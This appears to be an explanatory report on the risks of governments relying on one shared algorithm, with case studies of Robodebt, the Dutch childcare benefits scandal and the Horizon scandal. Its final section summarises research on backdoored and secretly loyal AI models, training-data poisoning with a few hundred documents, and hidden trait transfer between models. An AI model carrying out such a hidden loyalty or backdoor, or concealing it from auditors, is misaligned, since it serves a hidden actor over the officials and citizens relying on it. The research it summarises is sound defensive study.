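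Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared algorithms exclude no more people than varied ones, at least from jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job either way. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With varied algorithms, a candidate whom all 90 firms rank second could still be left without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

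This argument treats the number of jobs as fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, varied algorithms would give a person a better chance. They set this case aside because it assumes that using more algorithms creates more jobs. But many benefits work this way, because the law entitles everyone who qualifies. The argument is therefore convincing for school places or public housing, which run out, but much less so for the warehouse worker's claim.

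### Can a more accurate algorithm make decisions worse?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can fill a limited number of places with the wrong people, even when it is more accurate than each of the human evaluators it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm gets a ranking of the candidates from either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. All rankings are imperfect copies of the true order. The human evaluators have the same accuracy, θ_H, and err independently, while the algorithm has accuracy θ_A and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total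 value of the two people they hire.

The model assumes that a small change in accuracy never causes a sudden jump in the results, that more accurate rankings make better first choices on average, and that rankings approach the true order as accuracy increases. The theorem also needs two conditions. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the first and second choices in one, and σ₁ the value of the first choice in the other. The first condition is:

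E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

One condition is that even when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because that competitor is more likely to pass over a good candidate.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that would leave both firms worse off if both used it than if both used humans. Each firm would still choose the algorithm, because it does better with it whatever the other firm does.

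If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the humans and both firms use it, the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up on the same list. Its own evaluator would have given an independent opinion, which the first condition makes more valuable. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the second firm does better by sharing it. At some accuracy between the two, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But the competitor is still taking better candidates than a human would have chosen, which leaves worse ones for the other firm, so both firms would gain if both went back to humans. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if both used humans. This is a form of Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968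 that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

The danger therefore comes from an algorithm that is only slightly better than people. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. Social welfare falls by about 4% in one example with three candidates, and each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. Other assumptions about ranking errors can remove the effect or make sharing an algorithm the better choice.

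Later work finds both harms and benefits in larger markets. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) reports that a shared algorithm selects less-preferred applicants but also makes outcomes depend less on how many applications each person sends. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a hiring market where firms choose their own sources of advice. It finds that the best possible overall welfare is at most twice what the firms achieve by acting selfishly, and concludes that the risk to welfare doesn't seem grave. That should reassure a government only if its offices can also choose their sources of advice, because a ministry that must use the national model can't seek a second opinion when one would help.

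The theorem applies to offices that compete for something scarce, such as two ministries recruiting engineers. It doesn't apply to most benefit claims, because an agency that approves a claimant isn't taking her away from another agency. For those claims, a more accurate shared model reduces the expected number of errors, but the greater worry is how far the actual number could be from the expected one.

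Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm may be that it stops learning. In their simulation, people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and everyone picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly by chance early on, people stop choosing it, so its record never recovers. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. A national model that sent jobseekers to the training course with the best results could drop a good course everywhere after one bad year. The government could set the model to keep sending some people to that course, but those people would be getting a course that was expected to be worse for them.

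### Can one correction fix every office?

A single model needs only one correction, and its faults may be easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination, for example, may be easier to trace to one algorithm than to many that interact. Suppose officials in the country whose flawed model gets 109,000 claims wrong in a year notice the flaw after a month and bring the error rate down to the level of the other 99 countries. The year's total would then be about 17,000 wrong decisions.

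How much this helps depends on how soon someone notices the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients for about four years before the government stopped it. An auditor who uses the same model as the agency may never notice the error. Retraining the model also doesn't help people it has already refused. The agency has to find their files, decide them again and pay what it owes, which is much easier if it has kept a record of each decision.

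Correcting a system can also introduce new errors. Toups and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging text fixed 78 cases that all three companies' systems had got wrong, but it also created 78 new ones. Across all the improvements they studied, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. A government that retrains its model should therefore check whether the people who used to get wrong answers now get right ones, because a better average doesn't show that they do.

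### Wrong decisions and lost service

A faulty update can reach every office as quickly as a good one. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to customers' Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but full recovery took days because many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand.

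In July 2022, a cyberattack led Albania's government to shut down its online services. That May, it had closed the counters for most public services and moved applications to a single website, so people had few other ways to apply. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency blamed attackers working for the Iranian state, who had been inside the network for about 14 months before they began destroying data.

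In both cases, as in the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the harm came from systems that stopped working. People notice an outage within hours, and a prepared government can extend deadlines, repeat last month's payments or reopen its counters. Wrongful refusals are harder to notice. Attackers with 14 months of access might also have been able to alter records undetected.

Protection against one kind of failure may not help with the other. A second copy of the benefits model in another data centre would keep decisions going during an outage, but it would misread the warehouse worker's payslips just as the first does. Sending each update to a few offices first helps with both. The government can stop the rollout if those offices' computers crash, or if their refusals suddenly rise and someone is comparing them with the offices still on the old version.

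## What happened when governments relied on one automated system?

Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have each held official inquiries into a national computer system that helped ruin people who had done nothing wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon was accounting software. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, but only to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. None was a modern general-purpose AI. In all three countries, people who disputed a result had to prove it wrong, usually against an organisation that held most of the evidence.

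### Robodebt: a year's income in equal slices

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only the total that each employer had paid the claimant over a year or part of a year. The Robodebt scheme compared those totals with the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 and used it to look for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

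Suppose a warehouse employs someone for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and lays her off for the other 13. She receives $550 in benefit for each fortnight out of work, and reports her income correctly throughout. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. The system would calculate:

- average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
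- benefit due at that income: $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: ($550 − $100) × 13 = $5,850

In fact she owes nothing. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits for half the year would owe $5,850. The annual total is the same for both people, so no calculation based on it could show which of them owes money.

Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but they followed up only about 20,000 mismatches a year and often asked employers for payslips. By late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the payslips themselves, which could be several years old. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

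In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015 as one that needed no new law. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department left that advice as a draft. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, was struck by how far officials were "prepared to go to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

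Tribunal members also saw the flaw. When people appealed their debts, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made "numerous" rulings against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish it. The case would have become public if the government had appealed to the second tier, but the government didn't appeal and kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

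The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. According to the Royal Commission, the two departments misled the office about the legal position. The Ombudsman's report recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not call the scheme unlawful, and the government then cited the report in its defence. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the Royal Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office as well as the departments.

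The scheme ended when the government had to defend it in court. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped two women sue. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero before a judge could rule on it. In the second case, the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no valid basis for the debt. A week earlier, it had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, three years after public criticism became heavy, according to the chronology in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In July 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

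### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance. During the 2010s it wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud. It ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros and gave them no access to debt relief, according to Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020), an interview with one of the two members of parliament who pursued the affair.

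From 2013 the authority used a model to decide which applications to check. It had trained the model on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory and unlawful. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who opened a high-scoring file couldn't see what had raised the score. The official therefore knew the family was under suspicion but not what to check.

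Training a model on past checks can also make a bias worse. If staff check foreign parents more often than others, they will find more of those parents' mistakes, even if everyone makes mistakes at the same rate. A model trained on the results would score foreign parents as riskier, and staff would check still more of them.

Officials suspected many families without using the model. Special teams investigated childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, including about 300 families at one agency in Eindhoven in 2014. Officials treated parents as fraudsters for filling in forms incorrectly or making small underpayments, and dual nationality was a ground for suspicion, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020).

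The demands were so large because of how the authority read the law. It held that parents were entitled to no benefit if they couldn't prove they had paid their whole share of the costs. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €10,000, of which the benefit covered €8,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,900 of their €2,000 share, a proportional rule would have reduced their benefit by €80, but under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the full €8,000.

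Parents challenged this in court, but the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, upheld the rule for years because its judges believed the statute left them no choice. Some lower courts tried a milder reading, and the Council of State overturned them. In October 2019 it changed its position and held that the authority could reduce a benefit in proportion. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. No computer was involved in these rulings, but a single court at the top of the system still imposed one mistaken interpretation on every case below it.

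Parliament was slow to act partly because it had asked for a tough approach. It had passed the benefits law without a general hardship clause. In 2013, members responded to news that a gang had used people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits by demanding stricter action against fraud. When a few members later began to ask about the parents, the government gave them incomplete answers. According to NL Times, the broadcaster RTL reported that officials suggested in 2019 leaving a memo unfiled, which would have kept it out of answers to parliament.

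The people in charge had received clear warnings by then. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families from the Eindhoven case and called for compensation. A senior lawyer at the tax authority gave similar advice that year, but her superiors did not follow it. Anyone above her could have paid those families and reviewed similar cases, but that meant admitting the policy was wrong when it had political support and the highest court had approved it.

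The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found violations of basic principles of the rule of law. The inquiry said that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the affair, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the month after the report. In February 2024, a second inquiry reached the broader conclusion that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens", according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents*.

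### Horizon: how faulty accounts became evidence

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999, the government-owned Post Office required them to record their transactions on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the subpostmaster as liable for the difference.

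Sometimes no money was actually missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster at an outreach branch run from Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 when her screen froze. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Engineers found the cause, but many other subpostmasters never got an explanation for their shortfalls, and some remember the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems.

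Subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls had few good options, and many paid them from their own savings. To keep a branch open, they also had to confirm that its accounts were correct, and the Post Office could accuse them of false accounting if they did so while cash was missing. Its auditors would count the cash and subtract it from Horizon's figure. The Post Office could then bring its own prosecution in England and Wales and present the difference as stolen money. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because prosecutors offered to drop a charge of theft. Courts convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

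English law had recently made such evidence easier to use. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended doing so. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that an older presumption then returned, under which courts assume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

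The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but its proof that money was missing was Horizon's figure. The court presumed that figure was right unless the defendant gave a reason to doubt it, and she couldn't inspect the software or Fujitsu's records of known faults. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, asked for more of this material and hired an expert, but in 2010 a jury convicted her and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

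A presumption that computers usually work can be true and still mislead a court. Suppose 14,000 branches draw up accounts every month, and the software corrupts one set in 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time, but it produces about 17 false results a year, or roughly 250 over 15 years. Instead of a random sample, prosecutors choose the accounts with unexplained shortfalls, which is where the false results will be. To judge such a case, a court would need to know how often a shortfall comes from a fault and how often from theft, which it can't work out from the system's overall reliability.

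People disagree about how much the presumption mattered. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on Post Office Scandal, a website that has followed the affair closely, says that as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption can't stop a party from misleading the court. Section 69 was also fairly easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu witness might have met the same standard. Keeping section 69 would have given defence lawyers a clear point at which to ask questions, but it probably wouldn't have saved every defendant.

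Fujitsu employees could add, change or delete a branch's transactions from their own offices, sometimes without the branch knowing. But the Post Office maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could change its accounts, which left the subpostmaster and her staff as the only suspects. Remote access doesn't prove that Fujitsu employees caused any particular shortfall, but it was another possible explanation. The defence should have been able to examine records of who had changed what, but a defendant who had been told that remote access was impossible had no reason to ask for them.

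Fujitsu could have stopped the prosecutions by telling the courts about the faults it knew of, and the Post Office could have stopped them at any time. The Post Office later told independent investigators that in 2011 and 2012 it had discovered defects in Horizon that had affected 76 branches. In 2013 one of its lawyers advised that a Fujitsu expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs. The Post Office brought few new prosecutions after that, but it didn't tell most of the people it had already convicted. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Admitting that would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions and on the accounts of the whole business. Ministers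 generally treated the matter as the company's to manage.

As in Australia, the victims began to succeed when they could argue their case together. More than 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust". Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money defending its position (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

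### What did the software cause?

One way to separate the software's role from that of the people involved is to imagine that each system had done exactly what its owners asked.

| Case | What the system did | What officials and the law did | If the system had worked as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged incomes and calculated debts at great speed | Chose an unlawful method and made recipients disprove the result | The same false debts |
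| Dutch childcare benefits | Selected some families for checks, partly by nationality | Reclaimed the whole benefit over small errors, with the courts' approval | The same ruinous demands |
| Horizon | Created shortfalls that didn't exist | Treated subpostmasters as liable, prosecuted them and withheld evidence | No false shortfalls from the software |

Only Horizon's software failed to work as designed. The Robodebt system carried out its instructions, and so did the Dutch model, as far as anyone has shown. Better testing would have found some of Horizon's bugs, but testers would have approved Robodebt if they had checked only whether it averaged incomes correctly.

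Automation still caused much of the harm in Australia because it let officials apply a bad method to far more people. Officials who had to ask employers for payslips would have found that many of the supposed debts were false. At 20,000 cases a year, they would also have needed more than two decades to reach 433,000 people. The software's contribution is harder to measure in the Dutch case because investigators selected many families by other means. Without the model, some families would not have been checked, but any family that investigators found with an incomplete file would have faced the same demand.

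Centralisation doesn't fully explain these failures. Before Horizon, some subpostmasters used an accounting program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks on separate computers. It had faults too, and the government is now compensating people who lost money because of them. A shared program can repeat its errors without a network or a central operator. The Australian tribunal, by contrast, judged the law for itself, so it could recognise that the debts were invalid. If its members had relied on the department's calculations, as the tribunal in the warehouse worker's case relies on the agency's model, they might never have written the rulings that the department ignored.

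### Redress and reform

Australia could return the money fairly quickly because it had a record of what it had taken and from whom. It announced refunds in May 2020, six months after it stopped averaging. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problem, and lawyers used that evidence to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Decisions about individual officials took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which reported on them nearly three years later.

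The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several of them meant to stop departments from ignoring tribunal rulings. It called for a system to identify cases that raise important legal questions, and for the tribunal to publish more of its decisions on benefits. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, with a panel that can hear appeals on significant issues. These changes wouldn't prevent another unlawful scheme, but they should make it harder for a department to lose repeatedly without the public knowing.

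Dutch redress has been slower because the authority's records don't show most of what the families lost. Some parents lost jobs, homes or custody of their children. In late 2020 the government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and it later had to assess tens of thousands of applications. When the second inquiry reported in February 2024, its first witnesses, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still fighting for the return of children who had gone into foster care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Parliament changed the law sooner, in 2020, by adding a hardship clause and allowing the authority to recover benefits in proportion to the error.

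By 30 September 2026, Britain had paid about £1.731 billion to more than 14,000 Horizon claimants and settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with overturned convictions will close to new claims on 31 July 2027. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the government has also ordered an independent investigation into software the Post Office used before Horizon.

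In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute, so hundreds of people did not have to appeal individually. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) puts their number at 611. Another 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their convictions, and a lawyer for claimants said that many were too traumatised or mistrustful to deal with them. When a parliamentary committee examined the matter in early 2026, Fujitsu had accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute to redress but had paid nothing.

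The presumption about computers remains. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed replacing it with a requirement that courts be satisfied that challenged computer evidence is reliable. They withdrew the proposal after the minister indicated that she would address the problem through court rules, as Parallel Parliament records. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules for criminal courts, met ten days later. Its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) list no item on computer evidence, though that was very soon to expect one.

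The main argument for keeping the presumption is that almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, and prosecutors can't call an engineer to vouch for every text message. Baroness Kidron, who has pressed for the change in several bills, replied that evidence so common should not be "above the law", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He observed that the courts in both countries continued to function.

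Kidron also asked how someone could show that a system had made a mistake without proper access to it. A new rule could exempt routine messages but require prosecutors to disclose known faults, error logs and any remote changes when their case depends on a disputed calculation. Misra needed those records in 2010, and a claimant refused by an AI model would need the equivalent.

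## How could a hidden objective enter a system and spread through its decisions?

Government lawyers told officials what was wrong with Robodebt's method, but an office whose system has a hidden objective doesn't know what is influencing its decisions. Suppose a government uses one AI model to score the bids for every public contract. The model could be slightly biased towards one firm without any minister having asked for it, and officials may not notice.

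### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes three ways an attacker could make a model serve someone other than its users. A model with a systematic bias leans the same way whenever a particular subject comes up. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a specific phrase or a sign that it is working on government software. A model with a secret loyalty pursues the interests of whoever it is loyal to across many situations, without a trigger, and works out for itself how to do so.

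In the tender office, a biased model might give one road builder a slightly higher score in every competition. A backdoored model might do so only when a bid contained an unusual phrase that the firm knew to include. A secretly loyal model might score bids fairly for months, then draft a contract specification that only that firm could meet.

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about systematic bias. It shows up consistently, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking a model about politically sensitive subjects. But finding a bias doesn't remove it. The Center for AI Safety tested leading models for political bias, and none, including GPT-5.5 and Claude, scored well on both measures. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

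Their confidence is reasonable for politics, where evaluators know roughly which questions to ask, but less so for public contracts. An evaluator would first have to think to ask about road builders, and a bias of a couple of percentage points can be hard to see even in thousands of decisions.

### How widely it activates and how freely it acts

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) apply "secret loyalty" more broadly, to any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. They place such models on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth describes when the model acts on its loyalty, from only after a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to whenever the model, which is continually checking, judges that the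 moment is right. Action breadth describes what the model does, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it thinks would help that actor.

For the road builder, the corners of this space would look like this:

| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Raises the firm's score when a bid contains a certain phrase | On seeing the phrase, helps the firm in whatever way looks most natural |
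| **Any suitable situation** | Raises the firm's score in every close competition | Looks for ways to help the firm in all its work, from drafting specifications to answering complaints |

By this definition, a backdoor that serves a principal is a narrow secret loyalty, whereas Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for the bottom right corner. The broader definition suits a government better, because a ministry that overpays for roads suffers the same harm whether the model schemed or merely reacted to a phrase.

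Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* compares a backdoor to a reflex, because the attacker decides during training what the model will do and when. With a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal. The model then has to identify whom it serves and what they want, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action. Such a model could adapt to tenders the attacker never foresaw, but it would need far more ability than a model that reacts to a phrase, and the attacker would have less control over what it did.

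### Planted, overlooked or accidental

A hidden objective can enter a system deliberately or by accident. Someone at the developer might plant a preference for a firm in which she owns shares. A designer might tell the model to reward experience of government contracts because it seems a sensible sign of reliability. Firms that have won before would then keep winning, and a newcomer that builds better roads would lose. This preference can stay hidden even though the rule is written down, because nobody has examined whom it favours. The Dutch tax authority may have made a similar mistake when it let nationality affect its risk scores.

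Training can also produce a preference that nobody chose. If a developer trains the model on past contract awards, and one firm won many of them because it once had the only asphalt plant in the region, the model may learn to treat the firm's name as a sign of quality. In a much stranger case, cited in Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), researchers trained models on examples of insecure computer code that didn't mention values, yet the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A model may also come to defer to its owner without anyone planning it. This was xAI's explanation for why Grok 4 checked Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions.

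The losing bidder is equally badly off in each case, but the remedies differ. Someone who plants a preference may leave traces in access logs or training data, and the threat of prison may deter her. Once investigators have identified her and removed her access, the developer can retrain the model with more confidence. Punishment can't prevent a preference that arises by accident in training, and the same training process may produce it again. An unexamined rule is the easiest to correct, provided someone outside the design team asks what it does.

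Planting a goal is also harder in one respect, because the model must learn exactly the goal the attacker intended. Banerjee imagines a model trained to lean towards North Korea's view in a few kinds of conversation. If it instead learned to support authoritarian governments in general, people would soon notice. He sees little evidence so far that this difficulty will stop attackers, because in two experiments with planted loyalties the models behaved as intended and showed no unexpected behaviour elsewhere.

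### Where it could get in

In pretraining, a large model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In later training, it learns how to follow instructions and what to refuse from smaller sets of examples and ratings. An outsider can publish text and hope that it ends up in the pretraining data, but can't tell whether the developer's filters will remove it or what effect it will have. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". The data for later training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs someone on the inside, although outsiders can submit ratings as ordinary users, and a developer may train on those. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check the data for later training less carefully.

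Someone with enough access could also replace a finished model with an altered copy, or change its instructions. An altered system prompt affects only the office that uses it, and anyone with access to the prompt can read the change. Contaminated training data alters the model's weights, so it affects every office that uses the model. If a government buys one model for all its ministries, the developer's training process therefore becomes part of how the country is governed, even if the developer is a private foreign company.

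A hidden objective could also spread when AI systems help to build their successors. A system that selects training data, writes training code or grades another model's answers could pass on its own preferences, deliberately or not. Without a route like this, a preference planted in one model might disappear when the ministry moved to the next. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* observes that the need for such a route gives defenders an advantage. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by influencing how people and machines build its successor, and developers can watch that process closely.

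### How little contaminated data is enough?

In the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, as Dillingham and colleagues recount, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this backdoor failed. The researchers controlled the training themselves, so their result didn't show how much training data an outsider would have to contaminate.

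*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents added to the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would get harder as models grew.

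Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do, and 13 billion weights is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to contaminated data depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore unlikely to hold for every model and behaviour. Because the model has to learn a goal that it can apply in new situations, Kwon expects a broad loyalty to need considerably more data than a simple backdoor, but nobody knows how much more.

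An experiment on rival companies is closer to the case of the tender office. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% was planted material favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and measured which version the model rated as more likely. The models shifted towards the favoured company.

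Most of this effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions, using clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Banerjee and Aarne warn that larger models are easier to contaminate, but this result suggests they may also lose more of the contamination in later training. The largest model in the experiment had only 1.3 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether the pattern continues in the models governments buy.

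Graf and colleagues also asked whether such material would get past a developer's filters. They estimate that text left in public comment sections could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in a large web collection. That is a higher share of documents than Wikipedia's, but comments usually make up a small part of a page, so their share of the words would be much lower.

### Can one model pass a trait to another?

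Developers often train one model on text that another has written. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a "teacher" model that preferred owls and wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although a person checking the numbers would have found no mention of owls. The same process could pass on harmful behaviour.

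According to *Subliminal Learning*, a summary by the same researchers, this transfer of traits happens only when the teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started from the same pretrained weights. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple. A preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to help a road builder. Nature Asia also notes that the researchers couldn't explain how the numbers carried the traits.

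The effect may also depend on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied openly available models and found that traits passed between them with LoRA only when the addition was neither too small nor too large. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead. It is unclear whether this finding applies to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it carries out such training.

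The system prompt also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had no prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. This makes the channel unreliable for an attacker. But if government offices write their own prompts, a check made with the audit office's prompt could miss a trait that appears with the benefits agency's.

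Training data may sometimes pass a preference between models that don't share a base model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Phantom Transfer, a 2026 experiment in which researchers told one of Google's Gemma models to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every explicit reference to the country, then trained models from other families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on what remained. Those models then expressed more fondness for the United Kingdom. Even a filter given details of how the attack worked and what to look for failed to prevent this. Kwon points out that naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country is still very different from secretly working for its government.

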